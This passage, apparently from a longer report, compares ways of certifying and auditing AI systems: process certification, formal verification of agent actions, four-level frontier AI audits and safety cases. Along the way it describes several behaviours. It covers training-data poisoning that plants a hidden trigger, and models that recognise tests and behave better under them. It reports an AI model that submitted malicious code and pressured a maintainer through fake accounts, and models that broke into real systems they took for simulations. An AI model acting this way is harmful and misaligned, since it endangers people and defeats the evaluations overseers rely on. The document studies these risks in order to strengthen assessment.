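For each, the draft sets out ways to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve an attack, and to limit the damage. A chapter on testing covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, attacks by a "red team" and the criteria for passing. The draft also has a binding annex on the assets particular to AI systems, which Azouani's protection profile uses. A Common Criteria laboratory could thus test the same things the AI Act requires the provider to protect.

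CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate. This would be an important step beyond a list of good practices, but the criteria may be hard to make objective for image-based attacks, because two laboratories might try different patterns on the same network and reach different verdicts. The public could comment on the draft until 14 July 2026. The draft still has to pass a formal vote and appear in the Official Journal before providers can rely on it under the Act.

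Providers can already follow a finished document, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards institute, ETSI. However, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act, so following ETSI's document does not by itself give them the legal advantage of a harmonised standard.

### Certifying the product or the developer's process

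A product certificate applies to one version, and AI developers may change versions every few weeks. *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (ICCC, 2026), by an officer of Italy's cybersecurity agency, therefore asks whether it still makes sense to certify products the same way. One alternative is to certify how the developer works.

France's national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE) already certifies AI processes. Its *Certification of processes for AI* describes a voluntary scheme that covers design, development, evaluation and maintenance. LNE drew up the requirements with a working group of developers, evaluators and users that it set up in 2020. It audits certified companies after 12 and 24 months and requires a renewal audit after three years. Certificate holders include the road builder Colas and the bank Crédit Agricole, whose managers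 say the certified method helps them prepare for the AI Act.

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Evaluating artificial intelligence* distinguishes tests, in which the assessor runs the system, from audits, in which the assessor examines records, statements and other evidence of compliance. LNE sets no requirements for how well the AI itself must perform. An auditor could confirm that the train supplier had set a limit of one missed person in 100, tested the network carefully and met the limit. The supplier would deserve its certificate, but the network would miss too many people to be used on a driverless train. LNE tells developers that certification lets them "guarantee the performance" of their algorithms, but an audit of this type cannot support that claim.

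The advantage of an audit over testing is clearest when someone has tampered with the training data. For example, an employee could add several hundred pictures of people carrying a particular yellow bag and label them as empty track. The trained network may then detect everyone except people with that bag. A laboratory could test it on 100,000 ordinary pictures and find nothing wrong. An auditor could find the weakness without knowing about the bag, by discovering that any employee can change the labels without a second check.

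Process certification also costs less when a company has many products or retrains often. A company with 20 products, each retrained monthly, would need 240 evaluations a year under product certification but only one annual audit under process certification. However, a good process can still produce a bad network, and a buyer needs to know whether the specific network installed on the train is good.

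Both precedents assessed the development process as well as the finished product. RATP's suppliers had to follow a disciplined method, and RATP's laboratory then tested the finished computers. Common Criteria evaluators visit the developer's sites and attack the chip. Similarly, when a biometric system goes to a notified body under the AI Act, that body examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard for quality management, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), also known as prEN 18286.

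For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act allows the provider to plan certain changes in advance. Changes covered by the original assessment do not require a new assessment. For example, a provider might propose to install a retrained network whenever it passes a fixed test. This is more practical than a full assessment every month, but the assessor has to know how many versions the provider tried.

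Take a test that requires 3,000 encounters without a missed person, to support a limit of one miss in 1,000. A network that misses one person in 500 is twice as bad as the limit allows. Its chance of passing is

(1 − 1/500)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25%

If the company trains 100 such networks and gives each a new set of encounters, the chance that at least one passes is about 22 per cent. A laboratory that saw only the successful network and its perfect test result would have no reason to reject it. The 99 failures would appear only in the company's development records.

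## Independent assessment of general-purpose AI models

A company might give an AI agent access to its computers and ask it to cut data storage costs. The agent is a general-purpose model connected to tools that let it act. It could remove duplicate files, move old records to a cheaper supplier, or delete the only backup of the payroll. Developers train general-purpose models on a broad range of material instead of for one job, so the same model might also answer a patient's question about a drug.

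The railway system for detecting people on the track had no complete specification, but it had one task, stated limits on speed and weather, and an emergency brake. The agent has no fixed task, so nobody can list the mistakes it might make and set an error rate for each. Its operating domain is whatever customers ask of it. Stopping it isn't always safe either, because halting it halfway through moving a database may leave neither the old copy nor the new one working.

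Some researchers want to write the missing specification and prove that the agent's actions meet it. Others would omit the proof but keep an independent examiner and graded levels of examination, as in the Common Criteria.

### Proving that actions are safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's output would affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the output meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

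On Line 14, the corresponding parts were the assumptions about brakes and sensors, the invariant *x* ≤ *L*, and the proof tool Atelier B. As with a safety envelope, the verifier can check what the AI proposes to do, so nobody has to understand the neural network.

Suppose an AI plans how to heat a tank that must not exceed 50 degrees. According to the world model, each minute of heating raises the temperature by between 1 and 3 degrees. Starting from 40 degrees, three minutes of heating lead to 49 degrees at most, so the verifier accepts the plan. It rejects a four-minute plan because the tank could reach 52 degrees, even though an average rise of 2 degrees per minute would give only 48. The proof doesn't require the model to predict the exact temperature, as long as the true rise is within the range. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's co-authors,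 calls this a "sound overapproximation". The limit on a train's acceleration served the same purpose in the railway example.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with improvised testing at level 1, standardised tests at level 2 and a proven limit on the probability of failure at level 9. At level 8, which they consider the minimum for a strong guarantee, the examiner can at least calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined.

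The best argument for this approach is that testing a model can miss harmful behavior. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also train a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger, which testers would be very unlikely to guess. A verifier that checks every proposed action would reject the harmful one without knowing the trigger, provided that the specification ruled out such actions and the world model predicted their effects.

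### Whether anyone can formalise the world and harm

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain software faults in the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Other dangers are much harder to model. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict whether a new virus would harm people, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

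In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. This is right about proofs of the network itself, since even the largest network in the 2026 verification competition was far smaller, but it doesn't affect a verifier that examines only the proposed actions.

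Errors in the world model add up over a long task. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. If the verifier has proved a plan safe for *n* steps, the plan will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With *ε* = 1/1000, this gives 99 per cent for ten steps but 37 per cent for a thousand. The defenders therefore suggest approving a short stretch at a time and monitoring whether events match the model. They also point out that the verifier need not prove the whole plan safe if it can prove that a simpler backup controller could still recover the situation. This works for the tank, which an operator can let cool, but not for irreversible actions such as an agent sending an email.

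The specification is even harder to write. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. If developers used a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, an AI that tries to reduce complaints might learn to discourage people from complaining. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications become harder to write as the setting becomes more open.

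They suggest that the world model could allow for a range of human reactions instead of predicting one. This works for the tank because the range is narrow. For advice, the range would have to be very wide, and some reader could misuse almost any useful answer. A verifier that allowed for all such readers would reject nearly everything, like the detector that meets its specification by reporting a person in every image.

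Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so an accurate world model must be possible. Even if so, people might not be able to check such a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

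The proposal is much more convincing for narrow properties. Its examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Engineers could specify these properties without defining harm. Such proofs would make the equipment around an AI safer, but an assessor couldn't use them to decide whether to trust the agent with the company's files.

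### Progress since 2024

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which has a much narrower function than a general-purpose agent.

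By May 2026, the agency had moved the £18 million for that research to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, the programme's new director, writes in the plan *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international agreement to let powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper" has become less likely. The programme now aims to help people and AI produce proved software and infrastructure, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. CLEARSY's engineers found the same when Claude drafted their rules for railway data.

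Work on agents themselves is less advanced. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the correct form but often the wrong meaning, so an agent could be proved to meet a specification its user did not intend. Only monitoring during operation has reached commercial use, and its guarantees extend one or a few steps ahead. In one study, agents did not reliably complete tasks safely even when most unsafe actions were blocked. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents could learn world models that tools can analyse, but this is mainly a research agenda.

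### Audits with four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The auditors would see confidential information, check each company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, has founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

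The audits would cover the whole company, because an accurate report on one product can give a false impression. A company might protect its public chatbot well while its staff use a more powerful version with fewer safeguards. It might also guard the chatbot against misuse but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could run them without the safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

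| Level | Access | Main evidence | Independence | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly one system, from outside, for a few weeks or months | The auditors' own tests, and company statements that they largely take on trust | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Several systems, some of their internals, logs and staff, for months | Repeats of some of the company's own tests, and its safety cases | Waiting periods for staff who change sides, and income from several clients | Problems outside the sample, and secret training runs |
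| AAL-3 | All models, data and decisions, for years | Continuous monitoring, and accounts of all computing use | Payment from someone other than the company | Very sophisticated deception, and tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Everything, continuously, with unannounced inspections | Tamper-evident logs, and tests of the chips themselves | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

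They consider AAL-1 achievable now, for roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and recommend it as the minimum. AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more, and they want the leading companies to reach it soon. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

### How the levels compare with the Common Criteria

AAL-1 is closest to EAL1, where the laboratory tests the product with only a basic description of its interfaces. AAL-1 auditors would have somewhat more access, because they could also test the model without the filters that block dangerous requests.

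AAL-2 has features of EAL2, EAL3 and EAL4. The auditors would check the developer's test results, examine how the system works and see part of its internals. At AAL-3 they could inspect everything, including the weights, as a laboratory can examine the whole design at EAL5 or EAL6. But EAL6 also requires the developer to supply a formal model of the security policy, and AAL-3 has no equivalent requirement.

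AAL-4 resembles EAL7 only in being the highest level of its scale. At EAL7, the developer proves that the product's design meets its formal specification, whereas AAL-4 applies formal verification to the tools that keep the logs. Auditors could confirm that a company had trained only the models it declared and kept to agreed restrictions, but they would have no proof that those models behave well.

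The levels also assume different opponents. A Common Criteria laboratory assesses how strong an outside attacker the product can withstand, whereas the AALs rise with how much dishonesty by the company the auditors could detect. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditors may find mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to find fraud.

The audit proposal also protects independence differently from the Common Criteria. Under the Common Criteria, the developer pays the laboratory at every level and a national agency checks the work. Under the proposal, the company could pay for AAL-1 and AAL-2 but not for AAL-3, where an oversight body would also read the unedited report. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to company payment at the lower levels too.

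An AAL, like an EAL, indicates how thorough the assessment was, not how safe the product is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. There is also no agreed, detailed set of criteria for passing. If a company claims only that it "thought about safety" before releasing a model, confirming the claim is of little use, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards and informal good practice as well. That leaves open which standards a company must meet. A protection profile specifies them for security chips, but general-purpose models have no accepted equivalent.

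### Safety cases for general-purpose models

A safety case would at least make the company state its claims and connect them with evidence. At AAL-2, auditors would verify most or all of it, and at AAL-3 every important part. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four arguments such a case can use:

- The model is unable to cause the harm.
- Controls around the model would prevent the harm.
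- The model could cause the harm but can be trusted not to.
- AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

The company cannot argue that the storage agent is unable to delete files, because deleting files is part of its job. It can argue that the agent has no permission to touch the backups. An assessor can check this without knowing anything about the model, just as engineers can prove a rule about access to a smart card's memory. For the files the agent does have permission to delete, the company has to argue that the agent can be trusted.

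As models become more capable, fewer companies will be able to argue that their models can't cause serious harm, and their safety cases will depend more on controls and on trust in the model. The evidence for that trust comes mainly from how the model behaves in tests.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the similar danger for AI evaluations the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a general-purpose model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. OpenAI's November 2026 safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs of this in that model than in the company's earlier ones.

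Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. In 1,000 tests, an assessor would see about two violations instead of 20 and estimate the rate at 0.2 per cent. If the model recognised every test, the assessor would see none, and another 100,000 tests would not help. The statistics for the railway detector relied on the test cases being a fair sample of real ones, which is not true here.

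RATP did not have this problem because the line 14 software, given the same inputs in the same order, should produce the same outputs on the test bench as on the track. An AI assessor could try to make tests indistinguishable from real work, but the UK AI Security Institute has found the results hard to interpret.

In a test by the institute in July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. When it later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make the model attack less often. Newer Anthropic models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so these results alone do not show whether the newer models would behave better in real use or had only become better at recognising tests.

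A model can also cause harm when it wrongly believes that a task is a test. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real. An assessor who relied on the simulated setting to make the test safe would have missed this danger. The test itself needed a safety envelope, such as a network with no outside connection.

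Auditors at AAL-2 and above could also look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately performing below its ability, and confirm that the model they examined was the one customers use. They could compare test results with records of real work, which are valuable because they don't come from tests but may omit harm that nobody noticed.

### Findings that expire

An audit finding also depends on the instructions, filters and tools around the model. A company could give the storage agent permission to delete backups without changing the model's weights, and the earlier safety case would no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

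If an AAL-2 audit takes three months and the company releases a new version every six weeks, two newer versions will be out before the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. Each release or serious incident would also trigger a review, and software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of its stated assumptions no longer held.

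This suits AI better than the European rule that every product sold under a certificate must be identical to the certified one. But people have not yet agreed on which changes are large enough to matter. Certificates will lapse constantly if the threshold is too low and will cover models that nobody has examined if it is too high.

### Who can demand an outside assessment

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, the government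 was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission clearer powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when it suspects a large-scale risk. It can demand access to a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines. Companies do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

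The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is weaker. Its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains a general promise of independent evaluation under the oversight of national authorities. Developers commit to supporting such evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the declaration sets no common limits on risk.

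RATP's position was simpler and stronger because it could refuse to run the trains until its own laboratory was satisfied, without having to show that the supplier had broken a law. A large customer can set a similar condition for AI, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy.

But one customer's refusal would not stop anyone else, including the developer, from using the model, whereas a train that RATP refused to run could not endanger passengers. By the time a customer or an authority examines a new model, the developer's staff may have been using it for months and given it access to the company's code and computers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine this internal use as well as the products companies sell.
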